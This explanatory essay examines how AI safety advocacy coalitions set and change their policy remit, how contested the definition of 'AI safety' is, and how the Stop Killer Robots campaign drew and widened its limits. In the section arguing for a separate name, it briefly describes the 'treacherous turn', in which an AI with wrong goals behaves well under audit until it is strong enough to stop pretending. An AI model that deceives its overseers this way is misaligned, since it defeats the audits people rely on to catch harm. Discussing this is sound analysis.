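# How AI safety advocacy coalitions define and change their policy remit

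## What is a coalition's policy remit, and who campaigns on AI risk?

AI safety advocacy is campaigning to make governments and companies reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. It grew out of a small community of researchers who worried mainly about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of that worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. These researchers also often speak of catastrophic risk, a wider class that includes disasters such as mass-casualty attacks carried out with AI's help. Parents' groups, trade unions, churches and artists campaign about AI too, mostly over present harms, meaning the biased decisions, deepfakes, lost jobs and damage to children that AI already causes or is blamed for. Since 2023, people from all these groups have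 increasingly signed the same texts and backed the same bills. A coalition is a set of separate organisations or people who act together in this way while staying independent.

A coalition's policy remit is the range of things it treats as its business. Arguments about whether a group has "broadened" or "lost focus" tend to go in circles, because a remit has six parts and a group can move one without touching the rest:

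- the harms it speaks about, anywhere from extinction to electricity bills
- the technologies it covers, which might be every automated decision system or only the few largest models
- the policies it demands, such as a treaty, a licence, an audit or a right to sue
- the places where it acts: a state legislature, Congress, Brussels, the pavement outside a laboratory
- the tactics it accepts, from private briefings to civil disobedience
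- the members it admits

A hypothetical group called Brake wants Congress to require a licence for training the largest AI models because it fears loss of control. Recruitment stalls, so Brake starts to argue that the licence would also help against deepfakes, since an examiner could reject a developer with no safeguards against them. Brake now cites two harms instead of one, but it has not changed the models it cares about, the licence it wants, its focus on Congress, its polite letters or its membership rules. If Brake had instead campaigned for a separate law making deepfakes a crime, it would have widened its demands as well as its list of harms, and it would be spending staff time and political favours on something that does nothing about loss of control.

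Some groups accept members with a wide range of concerns but make a single demand and set strict limits on tactics. Felix de Simone, organising director of the protest group PauseAI US, says in Transformer's late-2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solution, a pause. The related group PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal.

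### The main organisations

- The Future of Life Institute dates from 2014 and works on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it, according to the newspaper report Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.
- The Center for AI Safety describes itself as a nonprofit that works to reduce "societal-scale risks from AI". It does research, lobbies and, more and more, runs public campaigns.
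- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, spent most of its first two decades on mathematical research into how anyone could control a superintelligence. It now argues in public for an international halt to building one.
- PauseAI is an international volunteer network that began in 2023 and wants a treaty to pause the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with the same central demand and its own executive director, Holly Elmore.
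- ControlAI started in Britain and briefs legislators on superintelligence, which it wants them to prohibit.
- Encode began in 2020 as a youth group concerned with algorithmic bias, and later took up catastrophic risk as well.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington for AI legislation, on present harms as well as catastrophic risk.
- Humans First has roots on the populist right. Its co-founder Joe Allen is a former correspondent for *War Room*, Steve Bannon's show, as Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* notes in retelling a report by The Verge.

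### Who decides the remit

That depends on the form the coalition takes, and there are four common ones.

The drafters of an open letter decide what it asks for. *#TeamHuman*, the web page of Team Human, a campaign fronted by video creators, offers visitors a fixed statement to sign. It says that AI "is moving faster than our ability to control it" and that the signers want a global slowdown through international agreements. Drafters have much less control over why people sign. Team Human's own page also covers scams, deepfakes, undermined elections and artists who must compete with copies of themselves, none of which appears in the statement. Outside promoters go further. The petition group Ekō, on its sign-on page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a broad set of principles that the Future of Life Institute released in March 2026, complains that AI is raising energy and healthcare bills.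 Signing also doesn't oblige a group to campaign for everything in the text. PauseAI and ControlAI both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* without taking on that duty.

The organisers of a joint protest choose the target, the demand and the rules of conduct, and anyone who dislikes them can stay at home. Organisers have less control than the drafter of a statement, because people bring their own placards and sometimes their own ideas about tactics. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist with reported links to the group Stop AI. Transformer reported that Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence, so PauseAI had to restate its limits even though nobody in PauseAI had made the alleged threat.

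When a coalition campaigns for a bill, a legislator decides what the bill contains. In California, an outside group can act as a formal "sponsor", helping to write a bill and campaigning for it, but a member of the legislature is the bill's author and accepts or refuses amendments. Encode, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the economic-justice group Economic Security California Action sponsored Senate Bill 1047 on these terms in 2024. Sponsors who dislike an amendment can argue against it or withdraw their support. For the length of the session, they publicly ask for whatever the current draft contains.

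The fourth form is a standing umbrella body with staff and a programme. Project Liberty, a group that wants to give people more control over their data, announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition on 15 September in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition has a chief executive, more than 50 member organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, and a five-seat steering committee made up of Project Liberty, the Future of Life Institute, the research institute Mila, Omidyar and Ergo Impact. Its five workstreams range from coordinating state, federal and international policy to building technology ("Designing a Pro-Human AI Stack"). Fifty organisations can't easily negotiate a programme line by line, so in a body like this the steering committee and staff presumably set the remit, and members mainly choose which workstreams to join.

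### The inside game

Until about 2023, few AI safety advocates campaigned in public. They took jobs in the leading laboratories, government or think tanks and tried to persuade decision-makers. Transformer calls this the "inside game". As a remit, it meant few members, polite tactics, technical demands and a focus on the few places that mattered.

For a while, governments and AI companies took steps that safety advocates favored. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a transparency regime for AI. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff away from leading laboratories to test models, and other countries founded similar bodies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 incorporated safety advocates' demands on transparency and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Safety researchers at AI companies secured computing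 power for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It is hard to say how much of this the advocates caused, since politicians had their own reasons to act after the release of ChatGPT.

Much of it was soon undone. President Trump rescinded the Biden order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act. Some critics also suspected that safety teams gave the laboratories good publicity while the race continued as before. The defeat of SB 1047 may have been the most disappointing, because the bill was the sort of modest measure insiders favoured. It covered only very large or costly models and required safety protocols, yearly outside audits, whistleblower protections and a means of emergency shutdown. Leading AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In August 2025, a network of political funds called Leading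 the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

Insider advocacy had some lasting effect, since the British institute survived a change of government. But presidents can repeal an executive order whenever they want, and there was no large public following to make repeal politically risky. That is the best argument for a mass campaign, and some of the insiders now accept it. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety publicised a retreat for actors and media executives, a songwriting contest, and its support for Team Human, whose creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total. The contest's $15,000 first prize went to a folk song about what people lose when machines take over making art. Funding for such campaigns seems to have come more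 slowly. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots groups badly underfunded compared with the rest of the field, though Gates founded one and is hardly neutral.

### What a coalition will trade away

A coalition that compromises on an audit schedule may refuse to compromise on a ban. The Advocacy Coalition Framework, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier developed mainly by studying American energy and environmental disputes, offers an explanation. In a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier and Christopher Weible (2007) sort the beliefs of people in politics into three layers.

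Deep core beliefs are the most general. They concern human nature, how to weigh liberty against equality, whose welfare comes first, and how far to trust markets or governments. People mostly acquire them in childhood and seldom change them. Policy core beliefs apply those convictions to a whole field of policy, such as water policy in California. They cover how serious the field's problems are, what causes them, and how much authority the state should have over them. Secondary beliefs (called "secondary aspects" in older versions of the theory) concern narrower matters, such as the detailed rules of one programme, its budget, or conditions in one locality.

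Sabatier predicts that bargaining and new evidence will change the secondary layer and hardly ever the layers above it. His example is Lake Tahoe, where people have a lasting policy core disagreement over whether to develop land or preserve it. The same opponents might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. For an AI campaign, the belief that companies must not build superintelligence without public consent would sit in the policy core. The model size at which a rule starts to apply, or how often auditors visit, would be secondary, so the theory predicts that the campaign would give these up first when a legislator wants concessions.

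However, coalition partners may place the same demand in different layers. PauseAI exists to secure a pause on training, while a trade union might support a pause but willingly trade it for a guarantee on jobs. This difference would not show until someone offered the guarantee.

The evidence for the theory is decent but mixed. Weible studied a Californian dispute over marine protected areas and found that organisations coordinated with those who shared their policy core beliefs, and that these beliefs predicted cooperation better than perceptions of who held power. But Sabatier cites work by Daniel Nohrstedt in which political actors gave up some policy core beliefs for party unity and votes. Edella Schlager, an early critic, objected that people can share beliefs without ever working together. The theory also does not fit AI policy neatly. Sabatier had in mind established fields observed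 over a decade or more, and his "advocacy coalitions" include sympathetic officials, researchers and even journalists. AI policy is young, and many of its participants may not yet know which of their beliefs are core.

Sabatier also argues that people remember defeats more than victories, and come to see their opponents as more powerful and more wicked than they are. He calls this the "devil shift", and it pushes people closer to their allies. Some advocates concluded from the veto of SB 1047 that the companies would never accept any compromise. They may have been right, but the devil shift would also tend to produce that conclusion.

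### Linking to a concern, or adopting it

Sociologists who study protest draw a second useful distinction, based on the idea of a frame, which is an account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what people should do about it. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) describes four ways in which a movement brings its frame into line with other people's, drawing on fieldwork among two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. Two of the four are relevant to remit, and *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) defines both.

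Frame bridging links two compatible but previously unconnected frames. In the late 1980s, West German activists against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their cause in this way to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. In bridging, each group keeps its own cause and works with the others where their causes overlap. In frame extension, a movement presents its interests as going beyond its original purpose to include issues it presumes potential supporters care about. A superintelligence campaigner who shares a platform with an actors' union to demand a pause is bridging. If the campaigner's organisation starts drafting a bill on actors' digital likenesses, that is extension. A rough test for extension is whether the group would spend its own money and call in favours on the other issue without its partner.

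Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied the West German campaigns, proposed that extending a frame to more problems can help it reach more kinds of people, provided the problems plausibly connect. But Benford and Snow cite studies of the nuclear disarmament movement and a Catholic liturgical movement in which extension led members to quarrel over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. Leaders do not always choose extension. In the American labour movement of 1866 to 1886, supporters stretched the frame, sometimes further than the leaders could accept, and the movement became unstable.

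### Alliances that depend on a vague word

Both theories assume that allies know roughly what they agree on. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, doubts that they always do. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023) describes about thirty long conversations in which he pressed people on what they meant by "consciousness". He collected 17 different answers, including introspection, the feeling of being awake, and a sense of where one's limbs are. Nearly everyone thought consciousness was valuable, and more than 80 per cent of those who heard the other answers seemed surprised.

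Critch calls this kind of alliance conflationary because its members rally around one word but mean different things by it. The alliance is large because each meaning attracts the people who care about that meaning. A clear definition would split the alliance into factions. Members may resist a clear definition, either deliberately or out of habit.

This is thin evidence. Critch reports the conversations from memory, and readers criticised the method. He names "safety" and "alignment" as possible further cases but does not argue for either. Still, the idea identifies a difference that the other two theories miss. The members of PauseAI US know that they have different fears, and they are united by a demand that anyone can check. A coalition for "safe" or "pro-human" AI can grow much larger without its members finding out whether they want the same law. Critch doesn't condemn such alliances,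 but in *Conflationary Alliances*, his introduction to the subject, he says he tries to build on a shared word only where he is willing to tell the people involved that they may mean different things by it.

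## Does "AI safety" mean every harm from AI or only catastrophes?

Critch suspects that the vagueness of some words, including "safety", holds alliances together. He had complained about "safety" before, in an interview that *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) reproduces. He recalled hearing many people claim that navigation for self-driving cars "is not really AI safety", and asked what would count if stopping AI-driven cars from crashing didn't. Critch calls preventing extinction-level outcomes "existential safety". *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021) quotes his definitions, which make it an extreme special case of AI safety "with unique challenges".

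How a coalition defines "AI safety" has practical effects. A legislator who asks to hear from AI safety experts might get a specialist in deceptive models or a specialist in biased hiring software, and the two will recommend different laws.

People on both sides appeal to the term's history, which doesn't help either of them much. In an undated essay, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute recalls that researchers worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015. The essayist thinks they stretched it to cover things like car crashes to make their subject respectable. This worked well enough that some of them later promoted "existential safety" to recover the original meaning. Alondra Nelson, who led the Biden White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, gave a different account to the journalist Reed Albergotti (2024) in *The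 risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. She said that academics and company trust-and-safety teams had always used the term broadly, and that the British government narrowed it in 2023.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from an older definition, used by the engineers who certify cars and power stations, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Systemic injustice and human extinction are both later additions to that definition. Fearnley and Habli take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to expand to cover new kinds of things and milder ones. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child, and now includes a single unkind act or an online message. Fearnley and Habli think "safety" has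 expanded in both ways, partly because AI systems can do things that a power station can't.

### The quarrel of 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, which cited, among other research, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the hazards of large language models. Three days later Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, the paper's four listed authors according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023).

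They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they said it directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way, including worker exploitation, data theft, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They blamed this on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They wanted regulation to make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and take responsibility for what their products produce. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

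In the reply, the four authors agreed with the pause letter that unelected tech leaders should not make decisions about AI. They said academics should not make them either, since many depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted a say for immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering chatbot outputs, artists and gig workers.

This complaint is separate from the claim that the "digital minds" are imaginary, and someone who takes extinction seriously could accept it. Nelson and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, made it in "AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science* in July 2023. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrow technical approach and asked for "sociotechnical" safety, which studies an AI system together with the institutions and people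 around it. They counted threats to human rights, social justice and democracy as safety problems.

Lazar then helped to organise a meeting of safety and ethics researchers at Stanford that November. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used a result from safety theory there to argue for inclusion. Suppose a person cares about several independent things, and a system optimises a stand-in that measures only some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang proved that, under mild assumptions, optimising the stand-in far enough makes the person arbitrarily badly off, because the system keeps taking value from whatever the stand-in omits. If each of those things is instead the interest of a different group, a group that the designers leave out ends up worse off than before. Audience members pointed out that the result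 may fail where interests overlap, as they usually do. The result also concerns what a system optimises, so it only indirectly supports including more groups in policy meetings.

Governments also had to choose a meaning. On 1 November 2023, during Britain's AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals (Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*). She mentioned a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* interprets her remarks as a challenge to the summit's focus on extinction and technical controls.

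### The argument for covering every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the most careful defence of the broad meaning. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. This includes work on bias and privacy as well as work on rogue AI.

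Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many safety researchers define AI safety as covering every harm from AI but do not follow that definition. The stated reason for the Alignment Forum, a site where such researchers publish, is the danger that misaligned AI poses to civilisation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower view the Catastrophic Conception. They also describe an Engineering Conception, which counts only work that uses safety engineering methods, such as listing hazards and estimating their likelihood.

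They then say that a definition of the field should explain why the field's standard projects belong together, and that it should help to reduce harm.

On the first job, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is as useful against small harms as against large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text that developers trained it on. A catastrophe-only definition would split this work, counting only part of it as safety. The engineering definition fails too, because it excludes the philosophical question of whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, on which much of the worry about catastrophe rests.

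For the second job, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects and consults experts only by how much they are expected to reduce harm from AI. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harms from future systems count. In the Engineering Scenario, only engineering methods count. The two restricted communities will exclude some useful projects and knowledgeable people without considering them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the catastrophic definition can lead to gatekeeping. If two teams ran much the same experiment on a present-day model, only the team that claimed its result would carry over to future systems could call the work safety research under that definition. The people who make that claim are mostly those who already accept the definition. Companies could also talk about distant dangers while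 resisting rules on the products they sell now.

Defining AI safety to include every harm from AI raises the worry that catastrophic risk would no longer be a priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority and would remain a priority if it deserved to, though they suspect that it doesn't.

That admission will not reassure anyone who thinks extinction is likely. The comparison is also weak because the Safe Scenario comes out ahead partly on its inventors' stipulation that its members rank everything by merit, which no campaign does. Real coalitions respond to donors, the news and receptive legislators, and those pressures may give a disaster that hasn't happened yet automatic priority or none at all.

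The Safety Conception is also narrower than it sounds. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out questions about who may legitimately hold power, and much of the work on justice for people AI has already harmed, because neither is mainly about reducing harm. These were among the chief concerns of the four authors in 2023, so a coalition could adopt the broad definition and still disappoint them.

### What researchers publish under the name

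Another way to see what the field covers is to count its papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two academic databases for papers that paired terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They found 117 more by tracing research related to 11 influential works. After screening, they kept 383 papers and sorted them into eight types of risk.

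The most common type of risk in the papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed was noise and outliers, where systems fail on mislabelled or unusual data. Lack of monitoring came next, followed by system misspecification, where designers get a system's requirements wrong. Undesirable behaviour, which included the papers that discuss existential risk directly, came last. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary safety work of fields like aviation. They fear that presenting it as a project about extinction will drive away researchers and make sceptics resist useful safety measures. They say they don't mean to play down existential risk.

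The count shows that journals use "safety" broadly, but a search for "robust" will also catch a lot of statistics unrelated to either side of this dispute. The review also omits the Alignment Forum and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears, a gap that its two authors acknowledge. Its eight categories cover a range of engineering concerns, but none is discrimination or the treatment of workers, so the review is better evidence for the older meaning that Fearnley and Habli describe than for the 2023 reply.

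### The argument for a separate name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and having banks' AIs make fair loans need different names because they are different problems. A name that covers both doesn't help a group decide which to work on first. Albergotti draws a comparison with the American agency that protects workers from physical injury. If that agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs, check every product for defects and cut carbon emissions, it would do all of this badly. An advocacy group with three lobbyists would have the same difficulty with fewer issues.

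The problems may also need different tools. An examiner can audit a lending system for bias by running it on many applications and comparing the results across groups. This works because the system behaves the same way in the audit as in the bank. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes the "treacherous turn", in which an AI with the wrong goals behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. A clean audit would reveal little about such a system. If a bank wrongly refuses people loans, a court can compensate them and the bank can repair its model, but neither remedy would be possible after human extinction. If catastrophic risk is real, most of the work has to be done before the harm occurs, based on evidence that would seem weak in a discrimination case.

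A broad meaning could also lead to neglect of extinction risk. Yudkowsky guesses that researchers on bias, many of whom scorn the idea of extinction risk, are broadening the term on purpose "to kill anti-extinction efforts". He offers no proof of that motive, but broadening the term could have that effect even if nobody intends it. In the literature that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, papers on extinction were part of the smallest of eight categories, and a specialty that small needs a label that helps donors and recruits find it.

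An attendee told Albergotti that some people at a White House advisory meeting in March 2024 had a more tactical worry, that a term covering both bioweapons and content moderation might come to mean "woke AI". Hardly anyone favours bioweapons, but content moderation divides the parties. The essayist from the British institute thinks something like this did happen. The Trump administration and parts of the technology industry used the association to dismiss fears about both unemployment and extinction, and some safety work was renamed "AI security". Nelson responded to the worry by saying that action on teenagers' mental health, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers had some support in both parties. If she is right, the political damage from a broad definition depends more on which harms a coalition adds than on how many.

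### Two camps, or many

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) challenges the division of this debate into two stereotyped camps. One stereotype is the ethicist who cares about social harms, traces them to unjust structures and thinks AI is overhyped. The other is the alignment researcher who cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes the hype.

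People who focus on AI's current harms and people who focus on catastrophes arguably disagree most deeply about how likely people are to build an AI they can't control. Many of their quarrels over money and urgency follow from this. They also differ in values, with one group leaning towards the greatest good for the greatest number and the other towards helping those who are worst off. But opinions on other questions don't follow the same divide. People who agree about extinction disagree about whether open-source models are dangerous and whether the AI companies' power is undemocratic. Security professionals, libertarians and people in poorer countries often fit neither group. The usual labels are also misleading, because "near-term" harms such as discrimination will probably last for decades and "long-term" harms could arrive within ten years.

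*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, based on 6,442 papers from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5 per cent of papers used the vocabulary of both fields, yet 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used both across their work. Roytburg and Miller classified people by keywords, so a stray term can make someone appear to work in both fields, but the share is large enough to suggest that the divide is not strict.

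Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, expected ethicists and safety advocates to tell each other to leave the debate, but he found that such demands came overwhelmingly from ethicists. Experiments can test whether attention to extinction draws attention away from present harms, and he thought the early ones gave little support to the ethicists' view that it does.

Bristow and colleagues suggest that one institution could assign different concerns to different departments. That would meet much of Yudkowsky's demand for separate treatment without requiring separate movements. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, say AI laboratories should not have separate ethics and safety teams.

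### A later attack on talk of superintelligence

The critique of 2023 has continued. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which Mitchell co-wrote, argues that a focus on artificial general intelligence makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, published a position paper in September 2025 that deals more directly with policy. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but make three objections to how longtermists discuss them.

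The first objection is that talk of superintelligence is deterministic, because it treats superintelligence as a fact to prepare for when a society ought to be able to choose or refuse it. The second is false precision. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people, outweighs any present concern, including human rights, but the 1 per cent comes from expert opinion rather than repeated trials. Loi and colleagues add that such calculations favour dangers with short, simple causal chains. Abuses of rights could weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy might fail to handle an existential threat, but longtermists give that path far less attention. The third objection is that the method looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but it discounts moral views that can't be expressed in numbers, such as those based on rights.

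The point about precision is a good objection to arguments that depend on trillions of unborn people, but many campaigners don't rely on those. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe within a decade at several per cent can argue from the risk to people alive today, as one would about a dangerous dam, though that percentage is still a matter of opinion. The charge of determinism applies more to the companies than to groups like PauseAI or ControlAI, which campaign because they think governments can stop superintelligence. On that question, their view is fairly close to AlgorithmWatch's.

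### One case under four definitions

Suppose a chatbot, over months of conversation, encourages a depressed fourteen-year-old to hurt herself, and she ends up in hospital. Her parents ask an AI safety coalition for help.

If the coalition follows Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the case is clearly within its remit. It would still have to compare this harm with others, and ask how many children use such products and whether a remedy exists. It would consult child psychiatrists as readily as computer scientists, and might back a law requiring companies to test how their chatbots respond to distressed minors. Helping the parents sue is less clearly within its remit, because compensation is a matter of justice. The coalition would need some reason to think the lawsuit would protect other children.

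A coalition that took its definition from safety engineers would accept the case too, because safety engineers have long counted severe psychological injury as a harm. It would want a hazard analysis, tests that simulate months of conversation, and an agreed level of acceptable risk. It would be less sure what to do if the chatbot had only made a child lonelier.

A coalition following AlgorithmWatch's approach would first examine who at the company decided to offer this product to children and what they knew. Loi and colleagues name emotional manipulation as an immediate risk that research on extinction can draw attention away from. Their method would involve a public investigation, an assessment of the product's effects on fundamental rights, and a role for affected families in writing the rules.

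A coalition that defines safety as preventing catastrophes could refer the parents to a children's charity, or it could look for a link between their case and its own concerns. One link is that the company presumably didn't want its chatbot to do this and couldn't prevent it, which is some evidence that developers don't control what they build. The coalition could therefore testify for a bill that combined age checks for chatbots with outside audits of the largest models. If the legislator later dropped the audits and kept the age checks, the coalition would have to choose between abandoning the parents and campaigning for something outside its remit.

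## How did the campaign against autonomous weapons set its limits and later widen them?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, has been arguing over its policy remit since 2012, longer than any other coalition that campaigns on AI. It is an alliance of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. It had 301 member organisations in 76 countries at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

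### Who founded it, and why they asked for a ban

Academics were the first to raise the subject of autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, began asking states for a code of conduct in 2007. Two years later he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted states to regulate robotic weapons. The big humanitarian organisations initially thought the issue sounded like science fiction, according to *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), a history that draws on interviews with campaigners. In March 2012 Article 36, a small British group run by two veterans of the campaign against cluster bombs, became the first NGO to call for a ban. Human Rights Watch, where staff had been passing round a memo on the subject without much urgency, soon started work on its own report.

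Representatives of seven NGOs set up the campaign in New York on 19 October 2012 and launched it in London the following April. In their launch statement, Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), they asked for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using such weapons, to be put in place before any army had them. A steering committee of nine groups made the campaign's decisions, and other organisations could join if they supported the ban and were willing to campaign for it.

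The roboticists had wanted regulation, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think expertise and competition led the campaign to seek a ban instead. Regulation would have meant technical arguments about degrees of autonomy, which the roboticists understood best. The disarmament groups knew how to campaign for a ban on humanitarian grounds. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's first coordinator, told the two scholars, "We don't do arms control." By moving early, the disarmament groups made sure that their version prevailed.

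The campaigners gave other reasons at the time. In a speech recorded in Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), her colleague Steve Goose said that governments would hardly ever give up such weapons once they had invested in them. He pointed out that states had agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 without waiting for casualties. These are good reasons to act early, but they don't explain why the campaign preferred a ban to strict rules adopted equally early, so the scholars' account probably adds to the explanation.

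### Leaving out drones

In 2013 many people worried about robots in war were thinking of remotely piloted drones. Goose himself objected to their use for targeted killings. But the organisers decided not to seek a ban on armed drones, because a person still chooses the target and decides when to fire. This gave them a simple test for which weapons they should try to ban. It presumably also let them avoid a fight over equipment that many armies already owned. Sharkey told the conference that 76 countries had drone technology.

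Some members disliked the decision. Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?* quotes a remark that a number of groups were "unpleasantly surprised" by it. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the roboticists' committee, reported a related worry from one of the conference workshops, that the campaign might seem to approve of weapons with a human operator if it opposed machines that act alone. He answered that members could keep opposing drones on other grounds.

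Participants at the conference did not settle whether the ban should cover policing, or weapons that injure without killing. They considered it acceptable for ships' defences to shoot down incoming missiles with very little human involvement. Inverse later reported an objection that the campaign's definition would also cover the American Patriot missile-defence system, which shot down a British jet over Iraq in 2003 after mistaking it for a missile, killing two people. Wareham replied that Patriots were "absolutely not" within the proposed ban, and that states would refine the definition.

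### What "meaningful human control" holds together

The campaign also stated its demand in positive terms. *Campaigner's Kit* (Hunt 2019), a guide for activists, describes the goal as keeping "meaningful human control over weapons systems and the use of force". Article 36 had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", and people could support it for different reasons. Lawyers doubted that a machine could tell a civilian from a soldier, or weigh a military gain against the deaths it would cause. Others wanted someone to be answerable when an attack went wrong, feared an arms race, or thought it immoral for a machine to decide to kill. Some officers regarded that decision as their job. By November 2018, 28 countries had called for a ban, and 26 of them had ties to the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc made up mostly of developing countries. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found that many of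 these governments mainly feared a wider military gap between rich and poor states.

The campaign's members did not have to share the same reasons for requiring human control, but they had not settled how much control was enough. Richard Moyes of Article 36 told the founding conference that participants agreed on the principle but had trouble deciding where to draw the line. He said that a person who "simply presses a fire button when a red light goes off" adds little.

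The campaigners discussed this gap openly and chose to accept it, unlike the members of Critch's conflationary alliances. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch reported from the legal workshop that negotiators usually agree on definitions last.

The drawback was that governments hostile to strict rules would help write the definition. In 2025 diplomats were debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes. In September 2026 they affirmed that states need human control and judgment to comply with international law. That makes control a means of obeying the law, which won't satisfy someone who objects to a machine killing a person even lawfully. The campaign had warned in August, in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), that the focus on compliance might play down the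 broader importance of human control.

### From a ban to prohibitions and regulations

Hunt wrote in March 2019 that the campaign's goal had not changed since it began. Later that year the campaign adopted a treaty proposal, drafted at Harvard Law School, that combines prohibitions with positive obligations (Human Rights Watch, 2020). By January 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) was calling for a treaty to "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons. The campaign now wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest.

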